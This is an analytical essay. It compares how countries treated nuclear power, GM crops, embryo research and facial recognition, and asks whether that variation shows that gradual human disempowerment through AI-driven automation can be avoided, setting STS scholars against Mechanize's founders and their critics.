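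Astrid Mager and Christian Katzenbach made a related criticism in *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology* (2021), their introduction to a journal issue on the subject. They argued that imaginaries are multiple, contested and commodified, whereas earlier work had often described one vision that a state carried out. Jasanoff had already accepted much of this in 2015, when she wrote that several imaginaries can coexist in tension within a society.

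Mager and Katzenbach called imaginaries "commodified" because technology companies, including AI firms, increasingly produce visions of the future and profit from them. This makes public performance weaker evidence of what people believe, because a spectacular launch may mostly reflect the marketing budget behind it.

The BSLS review also finds it odd that the book gives so little attention to how people absorb a vision through songs, newspapers, films or football matches. The Rwandan children wrote their sketch themselves, but the chapter does not discuss its content. Their jokes might have shown whether they shared the government's hopes or were only being polite to visitors.

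The concept's popularity has caused problems. By December 2021, 1,823 publications had cited the works in which Jasanoff and Kim set it out. Carrigan, who writes about its use in education, asks whether scholars are still comparing the same kind of thing when the imaginaries they describe differ so much. Hendriks and colleagues, who examined 306 articles from 150 journals, warn that scholars can apply the concept "over and over again" with little analysis, and so detach it from the theory behind it.

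That warning is a remark in their introduction, and they did not count how often the problem occurs. Their sample would have been poorly suited to counting it, because they left out articles that mentioned imaginaries only in passing. They did find that fewer than ten of the 306 articles examined historical imaginaries, while most covered the 2000s and 2010s. This is a weakness in the research, because Jasanoff says that imaginaries are durable, and a study of a few recent years can hardly show that one has lasted.

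### What would count as evidence against an imaginary

A researcher could probably find an imaginary in any country that has a technology policy, because the concept allows for several kinds of apparent counterevidence. Suppose she claims that a country has an imaginary of national greatness through AI. Protests against AI would not refute her, because resistance is one of the four phases. A rival vision would not refute her either, because several imaginaries can coexist. Even if official documents never mentioned the vision, she could still be right, since the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society describes many elements of imaginaries as tacit.

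She can use the definition for stricter tests if she chooses them in advance. She could interview engineers, officials and members of the public separately. If they described quite different futures, or only repeated a minister's slogan, the vision would not be collectively held. If the money and the agencies disappeared as soon as that minister left office, the vision would not have been stabilised. Speeches alone would be weak evidence, because official texts favour the views of elites.

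Scholars sometimes conclude that a vision is not a sociotechnical imaginary. Christiansen and Carton studied plans in Sweden to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Technical experts and some policymakers strongly backed the plans, but they lacked wider public support and were not firmly established in institutions. According to Hendriks and colleagues, the plans remained an emerging vision and had not become an imaginary.

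Showing that an imaginary exists does not show that it changed anything. A country might share a vision of clean energy but build wind farms because they were cheap. The South Korean poll has a similar weakness. Nearly 70 per cent of respondents were willing to give Hwang's team a second chance, but some of them may simply have wanted cures for their relatives. Asking about a foreign team with equally promising technology would have helped separate that hope from national ambition.

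## How countries adopted the same technologies differently

One can rarely tell from a single country whether a shared vision changed anything. Jasanoff therefore compares countries that faced the same technology at about the same time. If they imagined it differently and each then treated it in line with its own vision, the visions are a plausible cause of the differences in treatment. Other causes remain possible, because countries also differ in natural resources, industries and systems of government.

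The kind of difference between countries also matters. One country may refuse a technology that another accepts. More often both accept it, but one moves faster, uses it for another purpose or puts different people in charge. Britain and the United States both have fertility clinics, for example, but Britain regulates them much more strictly.

### Nuclear power in the United States and South Korea

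Jasanoff and Kim's 2009 article, *Containing the Atom*, followed nuclear power in the United States and South Korea from the 1940s to the 2000s. They drew on presidents' speeches, court rulings, government white papers, newspapers and official histories of nuclear institutes. They left out popular culture and images, which they thought important but beyond the article's scope.

In the United States, they argue, the government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and had to be contained. Containment included legal measures as well as the steel and concrete around a reactor. Congress capped what the industry would have to pay after an accident, and the Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978. People living near Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor had partly melted down in March 1979, wanted regulators to consider the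 psychological harm that restarting the undamaged reactor might do. In 1983 the Court ruled that regulators did not have to.

South Korea's leaders promoted "atoms for development" instead, a vision in which nuclear technology would help a poor country become an industrial one. They had military interests too. A physicist in the early nuclear programme recalled that President Syngman Rhee asked him in 1957 whether the country could build atomic bombs. Park Chung Hee, the general who ruled from 1961 to 1979, wrote the wider vision into the constitution in 1972, in an article that called on the state to promote science and technology for the sake of the national economy.

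The rules on compensation differed accordingly. In 1975 South Korean law limited liability for a nuclear accident to 3 billion won, then about $6.2 million. The government had raised the limit to 50 billion won by 2001, but *Containing the Atom* puts the corresponding American total at $10 billion. A low limit makes reactors cheaper to run and leaves more of the risk with people who live nearby.

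After Three Mile Island, American regulators tightened their safety rules, and for almost thirty years no utility ordered a new reactor. South Korean newspapers ran articles on the safety of the country's plants within days of the accident, but the government kept building reactors. South Korea had one in operation at the time and added eight more by the end of 1989.

South Korea returned to democracy shortly after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and opponents of nuclear power could then organise more openly. The safety of two planned reactors at Yŏnggwang became a heated issue in the National Assembly in 1988. The science ministry responded by inviting experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency to examine the design, and construction went ahead. In 1992, after protests over a proposed waste site on Anmyŏn Island, another ministry set up a foundation to reassure the public.

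Opponents of nuclear power did not always oppose the national vision behind it. In the 1990s an international consortium planned to supply North Korea with reactors of a South Korean design. Many activists who opposed nuclear power or sympathised with its opponents welcomed the plan because they hoped it would ease tension and hardship on the peninsula.

The South Korean government had more trouble finding a site for nuclear waste. From 2003 to 2005, residents of Buan, a rural town in the southwest, fought over a proposed repository. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries*, which compares the accounts of nuclear experts, environmental activists and local people, finds that policymakers gave little weight to the residents' own ideas of a good future. The government eventually offered $300 million, an annual fee and the headquarters of the state nuclear company to whichever region would take the waste,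 and the city of Gyeongju accepted.

In *The contested politics of the Asian atom*, Park and Sovacool suggest that nuclear facilities tend to end up in remote and economically marginal communities. If so, to keep their nuclear programmes going, the South Korean and Japanese states may have needed weak and willing host communities more than a public that shared their vision.

Energy supply may also help explain why South Korea and the United States adopted nuclear power differently. South Korea has very little oil or gas and imports most of its fuel, while the United States has plenty of coal and gas. The two industries were also organised differently. A single state-controlled utility built South Korea's reactors, for many years under military governments that could suppress protest. American utilities were mostly private companies that had to satisfy investors and state regulators. They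 had begun cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, as costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than expected.

Comparing two countries that differ in all these ways cannot show how much the visions contributed. The visions explain how each government defended its nuclear programme better than they explain how many reactors it built. They also did not settle policy permanently. President Moon Jae-in announced in 2017 that South Korea would phase out nuclear power, and his successor reversed the decision in 2022.

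Jasanoff and Kim's wider project was better designed to handle rival explanations. According to the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, it would include nine national case studies covering nuclear power, stem cells and cloning, and nanotechnology. A shortage of coal might explain why a country wants reactors, but it cannot explain how the same country treats stem cells. A national style that recurred across all three technologies would therefore be better evidence than any single case.

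### Austria's finished but unused reactor

The United States and South Korea adopted nuclear power, while Austria built a plant and then refused to use it. Parliament had approved the project unanimously, and construction began in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream from Vienna. In 1976 the government started a campaign to teach citizens about the benefits of nuclear power, which set off a public argument and large demonstrations. On 5 November 1978 voters rejected the start-up of the finished plant by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month.

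In *Analyzing the Social and the Technoscientific in the same Move* (2016), Ulrike Felt, an STS scholar at the University of Vienna, describes how this refusal became part of Austria's national identity through assembling, rehearsing and stabilising. People as different as nuclear scientists and groups of mothers first assembled a position from worries about health, safety, waste and foreign lobbying. As Austrians repeated and reworked this position, it needed less and less explanation. Politicians returned to it after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, when the chancellor spoke of a "coalition of reason against nuclear energy".

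This imaginary formed largely after the 1978 vote against opening the Zwentendorf plant. In *Nuclear Energy Futures* (2015), a thesis that Felt supervised, Bayer dates its stabilisation to the years after Zwentendorf and Chernobyl. Nearly half of those who voted in 1978 wanted to open the plant, and some of the others may have been voting against Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he would resign if he lost. The margin was so small that almost any influence on the campaign could have decided the result. The imaginary explains why no later government has reversed the decision much better than it explains the vote itself.

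Austria was at first enthusiastic about nuclear technology. *Embracing the "atomic future" in post-World War II Austria*, by Bayer and Felt, shows that officials and scientists built institutions for the atomic age and made it part of their picture of a progressive nation. Austrians later largely forgot this enthusiasm. Bayer thinks they replaced the memory with a story of public learning, in which protest corrected a policy that politicians had adopted under false pretences.

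Austria could manage without the Zwentendorf nuclear plant. It gets more than half of its electricity from rivers, and the plant's owners expected it to supply only about a tenth of the country's electricity. Utilities built a coal-fired power station at nearby Dürnrohr to replace it, and Austria still trades electricity with neighbours that run reactors, including the Czech Republic. But hydropower can't fully explain the refusal, because Austria had the same rivers when parliament voted for the plant. Neither hydropower nor energy needs explain why Austrians, as Bayer reports, later took a similar stand against genetically modified crops. Felt's case is strongest on those crops, because the habit of refusal carried over to a technology unrelated to electricity.

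Nuclear power supplied about 67 per cent of electricity in France in 2024, 32 per cent in South Korea and 18 per cent in the United States, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Germany, which once got about a third of its electricity from reactors, closed its last three in April 2023. Austria has never generated nuclear power commercially. A country's share is a poor measure of the size of its nuclear industry, because the United States still produces more nuclear electricity than any other country.

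France and South Korea both lack large reserves of oil and gas, and both relied on a dominant state utility to run their reactors. These similarities support the rival explanations. But Germany and France are rich neighbours that trade in the same electricity market, and Germany abandoned nuclear power while France still gets most of its electricity from it. Germany's coal made this easier, but the country also had working reactors that it could have kept.

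### Biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany

Jasanoff's 2005 book *Designs on Nature* compares how three wealthy democracies handled several uses of biotechnology. Her 1995 chapter *Product, process, or programme* had already given each country a label. American regulators treated biotechnology as a series of products and judged each one by its properties, regardless of how it was made. British regulators saw genetic modification as a new process that needed special attention.

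*Designs on Nature* (2005), a Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News article based on the book, explains that Germans worried about an alliance between science and the state that might lead to abuses of power. After Nazi eugenics, they wanted strict law to control such an alliance. The German label reflects this worry and does not mean that Germany adopted biotechnology as a government programme. Monika Kurath's review, also titled *Designs on Nature* (2006), finds the distinction unclear because German regulators also focused on the process of genetic modification.

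Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) describes the three countries' laws on crops and embryo research at that time, which show what these approaches meant in practice.

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility treatment | Private clinics decide which tests to offer | A national authority licenses every clinic | Clinics may create at most three embryos and must implant them all |
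| Surrogacy | Some states, such as California, are very permissive | Legal, but courts do not enforce agreements | Illegal |
| Embryonic stem cells | Federal money only for cell lines that existed by August 2001 | Research allowed on embryos up to about 14 days old | Scientists may import older cell lines but may not destroy embryos |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops | Farmers grow them widely | Government approves one maize and refuses two other crops | Growers must register their fields and compensate neighbours for contamination |

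Jasanoff sums up the contrast by how each country treated "monsters", her word for living things that cross accepted boundaries. The United States encouraged them, Britain permitted them and Germany forbade them. American companies and patients tended to try something first, and courts settled the disputes afterwards. In Britain an expert body decided difficult cases. German lawmakers tried to prevent such cases, so that, for instance, there would be no frozen embryos to dispute.

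Some people got treatment abroad that stricter rules at home did not allow. British law did not allow Diane Blood, an Englishwoman, to conceive with sperm that doctors had taken from her dying husband without his consent. In 1997 she won the right to take the sperm to Belgium for treatment, and she later had two children.

German rules also relied on other countries. A 2002 law let researchers use stem cells created abroad before a fixed date, so that no embryo would die for German science. In 2008 parliament moved the date to May 2007 because the older cells were no longer good enough for research. German scientists thus took part in the field, but more slowly and under tighter control than their British colleagues.

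### Why Europeans rejected GM food

The three countries' approaches to GM crops were more alike at first than they later became. In 1986 the White House decided that existing laws were enough to regulate biotechnology. Britain also began fairly permissively, though its experts worried more about the environment. According to figures Jasanoff cites, American farmers had planted almost three-quarters of the world's GM acreage by 2000. Today more than 90 per cent of American maize and soybeans are genetically modified.

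British consumers turned against GM food after a scandal over beef. In 1996 the government admitted that "mad cow" disease had probably spread from cattle to people, which its advisers had said would not happen. The government responded to the opposition to GM food with a broader advisory commission and a national debate called *GM Nation?*. In 2004 it approved one GM maize, but the manufacturer withdrew the crop a few weeks later, and British farmers have never grown a GM crop commercially.

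Germany passed its strict law on GM crops in 2004 without a comparable public outcry. But state authorities said that year that farmers were growing GM maize on 29 undisclosed plots around the country, after vandals had destroyed a research field. In 2009, the government banned the only GM maize that German farmers were growing.

Jasanoff thinks these histories show the influence of political culture, meaning a country's settled ways of making public decisions and deciding whose knowledge to trust. Erik Millstone (2006), in *Regulatory diversity*, largely agrees with her but describes a more specific mechanism. Until 1997, European manufacturers were willing to use GM ingredients and shops were willing to sell the products. Then the European Union required labels. Shoppers said they would not buy the labelled products, so retailers stopped stocking them and manufacturers changed their recipes.

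American shoppers may have felt much the same. An unpublished government survey found that about 74 per cent of Americans wanted labels on GM food. In another survey, from 2000, 57 per cent said a label would make them less likely to buy it. If Millstone is right, a single labelling rule could account for much of the difference in what people ate. Jasanoff could reply that the American approach made labels seem unnecessary, since regulators who judge only the final product see no reason to tell shoppers how it was made.

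Federal law in the United States has required labels on many "bioengineered" foods since 2022, and Americans have not stopped buying them. This is only a rough test of what labels do, because companies may use a code that shoppers have to scan, and by 2022 people had been eating these foods for 25 years. But it suggests that labels have little effect unless shoppers distrust the food and supermarkets are nervous about selling it.

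Industry and farming probably mattered as well. American companies developed many of the first GM crops, and large American farms could save a lot of labour by planting varieties that tolerate weedkiller. European farmers had less to gain. But European livestock farmers import large amounts of GM soya as feed, so Europe never refused the technology completely. The main differences are where people grow the crops and whether they knowingly eat them.

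Jasanoff's design rules out some of these explanations better than the nuclear study could. All three countries were rich democracies with strong universities and drug companies, so wealth and scientific ability cannot explain much of the variation. She also follows each country across several applications, which shows that general enthusiasm for technology does not explain the results either. The United States was permissive about GM crops but restricted federal funding for stem cell research, while Britain did roughly the reverse.

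If American institutions favour innovation, Jasanoff needs to explain their caution about embryos. She attributes it to electoral politics. President George W. Bush opposed "science which destroys life in order to save life", and she argues that he used this language to keep the religious voters he needed. That may be true, but it explains the exception by one president's coalition rather than a lasting national style. Bush's successor, Barack Obama, lifted the restriction in 2009. The rules on fertility clinics fit her account better, because private American clinics kept wide freedom under presidents of both parties.

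### Public attitudes to AI and its use

Most evidence on AI comes from surveys and estimates of use, which record differences between countries but don't show how those differences arose. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans and a median of 34 per cent across all the countries.

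These attitudes predict AI use poorly. Microsoft estimated that about 28 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The figure was about 31 per cent in South Korea, where people were far less worried, and 64 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft bases these estimates on activity on its own products and adjusts them for people who use other devices, so a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence of a real difference.

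AI use by businesses varies even within a single legal system. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, 20 per cent of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share was 42 per cent in Denmark and about 5 per cent in Romania. Both countries are subject to the AI Act, so the law cannot explain the gap. Denmark is richer and its companies adopted other digital tools earlier, which probably explains more of the gap than any national vision of AI does.

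The Pew survey does not show that South Koreans' relative calm about AI is connected to the older vision of atoms for development. Respondents could also answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and those who did may have had serious worries. A better test would be to ask South Koreans what they expect AI to do for their country and compare their answers with what they say about other new technologies.

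### Rules for live facial recognition

Live facial recognition is a clearer example of one use of AI that governments treat differently. Cameras scan the faces of people passing by, and software immediately compares them with a list of people the police want to find. An officer then decides whether to stop anyone the system matches.

The EU's AI Act has restricted police use of live facial recognition in public places since February 2025. Police may use it only for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. The member state must first have passed a law allowing such use, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Searches of recorded footage fall under separate, less strict rules.

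Police in England and Wales have much more freedom. They use live facial recognition under general policing powers, subject to human rights, equality and data protection law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Forces changed their policies and kept using the technology. The government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025.

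The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition, so cities and states make their own rules. In 2019 San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using it, but many American cities have no specific rule. China has had national regulations since June 2025. A business there may not make facial recognition the only way for customers to prove who they are if another method would work. Cameras in public places must carry a clear sign and serve public security, which leaves the authorities wide scope to use them.

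China, Europe and the United States disagree more about what facial recognition should be used for and who should control it than about whether it should exist. In China, shops face tighter limits than the police, while Europe's strictest rules apply to the police. Each arrangement also follows older institutions. The United States leaves most policing to local governments, so its rules would probably vary from place to place even if all Americans shared the same view of facial recognition.

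In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, but national governments insisted on exceptions for the police. The final European rule was a compromise between the two, so it is weak evidence that Europeans share a single vision of how the police should use AI.

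## Whether national variation shows that disempowerment is avoidable

Countries have treated nuclear power, GM crops and facial recognition differently, and many STS scholars conclude that no technology, including AI, determines a society's future. *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (University of Sussex, 2026) reports that two of the university's academics made this case to UNESCO. They argued that power over choices about technology shapes the future, and that the groups with most of this power benefit when technology seems to leave no choice.

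Applied to gradual disempowerment, the argument has four steps:

1. Similar technologies had different outcomes in different societies.
2. Technology alone therefore did not fix those outcomes.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that matter.
4. Technology alone therefore does not fix whether AI disempowers people.

### Testing the four steps

The national histories support the first step, but only for some outcomes. Countries differed in how many reactors they built, who could have fertility treatment and whether farmers grew GM maize, but all of their economies and governments still needed people. The cases therefore contain no variation in the outcome that worries Kulveit and colleagues, so we can learn little from them about whether it is avoidable.

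Scholars also tend to study technologies that countries disagreed about. Few would write a comparative history of a technology that most countries adopted in much the same way, such as the zip fastener. A fair count would include such cases too.

The second step is sound, because if the same technology led to different results, something else must have contributed. But that other factor could have been geography rather than choice, as Austria's rivers suggest, and the technology may still have limited the range of results.

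The innovation researcher Matt Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, reached a similar view by imagining human history rerun from soon after our species evolved. Inventors explore only some of the enormous number of possible technologies, and a design that gets ahead early, often by luck, tends to stay ahead. He therefore expects the timing, order and details of inventions to vary a great deal. But useful technologies may be rare, and inventors can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes, so he suspects that the major technologies would appear eventually. If he is right, countries could differ in all the ways Jasanoff describes while the broad course of technology remained hard to change.

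The third step needs the most defence. Earlier technologies are a good guide to AI only if AI is about as easy to do without, societies lose about as little by refusing it, and it leaves people with as much to contribute. Critics of the argument dispute that AI meets any of these conditions.

Someone could accept all four steps and still expect disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues blame competition, not technology alone. They cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued that economic and military rivalry can constrain societies in the long run even when everyone is free to act uncompetitively for a while. An STS scholar who disagrees has to show that societies can also resist the competition.

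### Mechanize's case that the future is fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argued that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides now. They compared civilisation to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. In their view, AI agents that fully replace human workers are also inevitable, so people can choose only whether to hasten their arrival or wait for others to build them.

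The founders' first evidence is simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to produce aluminium with electricity. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, whom the founders quote, thought that discoveries made only once were the exception in science. The founders estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

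Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other, and infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies find sooner or later. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids, taxed their subjects through officials and kept professional armies.

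The founders also argue that whether a country can refuse a technology depends on what it would lose. Countries could limit nuclear power, they say, because coal, gas and rivers also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Britain could not stop its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the nineteenth century, and the United States failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s. The founders call human cloning a "genuine counterexample", but they think it would take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage. AI, they argue, could raise productivity in almost every activity, so a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

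The founders expect the same pressure to favour replacing workers over assisting them. A vacuum cleaner helps a person clean a room faster but still needs someone there, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. If the founders are right, AI resembles nuclear weapons more than nuclear power, and the third step of the STS argument fails.

### Replies to Mechanize

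Simultaneous discovery shows that a particular inventor was dispensable. If Bell had never filed his patent, Gray would probably have had a telephone to sell. But Hall and Héroult both lived in industrial societies and had access to much the same chemistry, so their simultaneous discovery reveals little about what a society with other priorities would have invented. Such cases also concern only the invention of a technology, not how widely people use it.

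Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* names the view of Mechanize's founders after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. Drago argues that a few decisions brought AI forward by decades. Google published the research behind today's language models when keeping it secret might have earned more money. Donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and it later released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. Nobody can rerun the period to check Drago's estimate, and Mechanize's founders already accept that people can speed up a technology.

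Drago has a better case against the comparison of isolated societies. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions of separate civilisations. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but, as he points out, built no carts. Some historians say this was because they lacked suitable animals. Drago answers that porters could have pushed barrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas also never developed states of their own, because people solved coordination problems in other ways.

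The Aztec example has a further weakness. The two societies shared irrigation and street grids but differed in ways that helped decide the war. The Spanish had ocean-going ships, steel weapons and horses, and by 1521 Cortés and his local allies had captured the Aztec capital. Technology was only part of the cause, since smallpox and those allies did much of the damage. But the conquest still gives some support to the founders' argument about abstaining, because a society without its rival's weapons may lose the power to live as it chooses.

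In *No True Scotland*, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas would count old and new cases alike, whether or not they support the idea of a single path. A determinist could dismiss the older cases as too old to matter, but Maas objects that excluding every society with an unusual history makes determinism impossible to refute. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom he discusses, thought that capitalism made technical change easier to predict because markets push firms in similar directions. Maas replies that earlier farming societies also innovated. Historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, so they cannot be sure which earlier paths led nowhere.

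That is a good reason to keep the Mexican wheel as evidence, though it deserves less weight than a modern case because AI companies compete for customers and investors in a way that Inca porters did not. Maas has also collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, restrained or abandoned a technology, many of which still need analysis. The ones that would test Mechanize's claim are those where the technology promised a large advantage quickly.

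Drago makes a similar complaint about the founders' use of that condition. The founders can say that a technology's advantages were decisive if countries adopt it, and too small or too slow if countries refuse it. Their treatment of cloning shows how this could happen. But the claim need not be circular. Researchers could ask experts to judge a technology's likely advantages from old records, without telling them which countries adopted it, and then compare those judgements with what happened.

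The essay's examples of failed restrictions also support a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. Britain tried to keep other countries from getting its machinery, and the United States restricted encryption that programmers abroad could write for themselves. These cases show how hard it is for one government to contain a useful technology, but in neither did the main powers try to contain it together. They did try with nuclear weapons, with mixed results. Nine countries have such weapons, but many others could have built them and chose not to, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. A treaty and American promises to defend allies helped, but neither persuaded the countries with the largest arsenals to give them up.

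Drago's positive example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power long before they could compete with coal, and costs fell as manufacturers gained experience. He wants investors and engineers to do the same for AI that helps people work. These tools could include models that serve one person's interests, cheap systems that small groups run on their own equipment, and specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He thinks such tools would have more potential customers than full automation, so their makers could learn and improve faster.

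Energy policy shows that people can steer a technology by making a better alternative. But solar power had a lasting advantage once the panels were cheap, because sunlight is free. Human workers have no comparable advantage over machines that keep improving. Drago's case also rested partly on how poorly AI agents worked in 2025, which developers were already trying to fix. He admits that he cannot guarantee success. He also has a commercial interest, since his company, Workshop Labs, is building AI that serves individual users. Mechanize likewise has an interest in recruiting engineers to automate jobs.

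### Open outcomes that nobody controls

Even if Mechanize's founders are wrong and AI's future is open, people may not be able to choose it. An outcome is contingent if it could have turned out otherwise, and controllable if some person or group can reliably bring about the version they want.

In September 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have ordered retaliation. The episode is good evidence that history can depend on one person, but poor evidence that anyone controls it, because no government had planned for Petrov's scepticism and a different officer might have believed the warning.

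Societies can also lose control of an outcome through ordinary purchasing. In *Critical Constructivism*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg agrees with other STS scholars that technology does not develop along a fixed path. Yet he observes that managers had tight control over workers in both capitalist Western and communist Soviet factories. He explains that the Soviets had adopted Western machines and management methods. Western owners had divided skilled work into simple tasks, which made labour cheaper and let managers set its pace. When Soviet planners copied the equipment, they also copied this relationship between managers and workers.

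Factories might have developed differently if other people had designed the first ones, but that possibility was of little use to a Soviet worker. Countries could face a similar problem with AI if most of them buy it from a few foreign companies. Each could write its own rules on facial recognition or medical advice and still depend on the same models, and on their designers' assumptions about which decisions to leave to software. The differences between national rules would then make each country seem to have more control than it did.

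Feenberg argues that the public is now educated enough to debate with experts, and that nothing about modern technology prevents more people from taking part in its design. His history suggests that people should seek this influence early, before other firms and countries copy the first designs.

Delay may matter more than Mechanize's founders think. They concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, but they treat delay as unimportant because the outcome stays the same. For gradual disempowerment, a delay could change the outcome. A government that had ten more years before machines did most work could settle who owns them and how to tax them while it still relied on its citizens' labour. Clancy also thinks policy can strongly affect when technologies arrive and in what order. Citizens would benefit only if they used the time, and a delay in one country would not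 slow its rivals.

### Countries that abstain alone

A country may control its own use of AI and still lose influence to countries that use more of it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up AI's economic benefits to keep people in charge, the strongest economies may end up where people have the least power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) offers a reason for governments to fear this. States have no higher authority to protect them, so they try to preserve their relative power even if they don't want to dominate anyone. Kulveit and colleagues also quote MacInnes and others, who warn that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

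National variation does not answer this objection, because we would expect countries to differ if the objection were right. Some countries would abstain and still be harmed by those that did not. Austria rejected nuclear power more than seven years before the Chernobyl reactor exploded, but radioactive fallout still reached it.

One reply is that countries rarely have to accept or refuse a whole technology. A government could let companies use AI to design medicines but forbid courts to use it for sentencing. That ban would cost the economy little, so rival countries would gain little by going without one. This reply is weaker for armies and large companies, where human control may be expensive and where Kulveit and colleagues expect competitive pressure to be greatest.

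Weaker countries can also survive beside stronger ones. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still independent, helped by a regional defence treaty and the restraint of more powerful countries. A country that limited AI might need similar protection. It could set the limits on its own, but it would depend on an agreement among other countries to keep them.

### When institutions no longer need people

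The third objection is that the people in Jasanoff's histories influenced technology partly because someone depended on them. Sugar factories in Mauritius needed the planters' cane, British supermarkets needed shoppers who would buy their food, and Austrian politicians needed votes. Co-production does not imply that people will always have such leverage, but the case studies all come from societies in which they did. If AI takes over people's work, that may no longer be true. Comparing more countries would not help, because every country in the past has needed its people.

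The closest precedent is the rentier state, whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments can ignore most of the population and use the money to keep elites and soldiers loyal. Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, are more hopeful. In *Life after work* (2025), they accept that full automation may push wages below what a person needs to survive, but they observe that people also earn income from investments. According to Drago, they add that governments already redistribute a great deal of money that the rich would prefer to keep, and they cite Qatar as a country that shares its wealth.

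Drago answers that most oil states have treated their people much worse. He says governments that did share the money usually did so because citizens could threaten their hold on power, and automated police could remove that threat. He also quotes Barnett's earlier estimate of a two-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within a century. If that happened, most people would depend on property and payments that only a government could protect. They might live comfortably, but they would have little power to change the arrangement.

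Oil states differ from one another, however, and this variation is more relevant to disempowerment than national variation in reactors or crops. Norway became a major oil producer and remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that institutions built while a state needs its people can outlast part of that need. But Norway still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, ministries and army. It is therefore evidence about what happens when a government depends less on its citizens, whereas AI might end that dependence altogether.

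Societies can also make people necessary by law. A criminal court in England needs twelve jurors for a serious trial, even if a panel of judges could reach a verdict faster. Parliament could similarly require a human official to approve every eviction, or a human officer to authorise every use of force. Jasanoff's work is relevant because it treats whose participation counts as partly a legal and political question. Kulveit and colleagues also propose rules of this kind, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more money a rule costs, the more firms stand to gain by evading it. Keeping people across the economy in jobs that machines could do better would cost far more than juries do.

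### Which claim of inevitability the argument defeats

The STS argument is a good reply to the claim that people will lose influence whatever anyone does. One set of choices that would prevent the loss is enough to refute that claim. Voters, courts and parliaments have changed how countries used powerful technologies, sometimes at a cost to industry. If all the main governments agreed to keep people in charge of armies, courts and large companies, nothing in AI's design would force them to abandon the agreement. They might fail to enforce it, but that would be a political failure.

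The claim that people will lose influence unless governments and firms coordinate is much harder to refute with examples of national variation. A counterexample would be a society that gave up a technology with quick and large advantages while its rivals used it, and that kept its independence and standard of living without their help. None of the national histories qualifies. Austria could use hydropower and imported electricity instead of nuclear power, Germany could import stem cells, and European farmers who grew no GM soya could still buy it as feed.

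Japan's rulers restricted firearms in the seventeenth century, though historians disagree about how far the country gave them up. Japan was largely closed to foreigners at the time and faced little military pressure from abroad. After American warships arrived in 1853, it bought modern weapons. This history fits the conditional claim better than the idea that one society can keep rejecting a technology on its own.

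These cases do not prove that coordination is necessary either. Most of them involve technologies that a country could refuse without losing much, so they provide little evidence for or against the need for coordination when a country would lose a lot by refusing.

### What evidence about AI would change the comparison

AI would look more like earlier technologies if countries with access to equally capable systems kept using them in different ways for many years. Differences in the first years of adoption are weaker evidence, because slower countries may catch up. The analogy would also be stronger if firms that kept people in charge of important decisions held their market share against firms that did not, or if a country with strict limits on AI continued to attract investment.

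The analogy would be weaker if countries with very different laws ended up with the same arrangements, especially if the stricter ones relaxed their rules after losing business. Drago would have less reason for hope if customers abandoned AI tools that assist workers as soon as full automation became cheaper.

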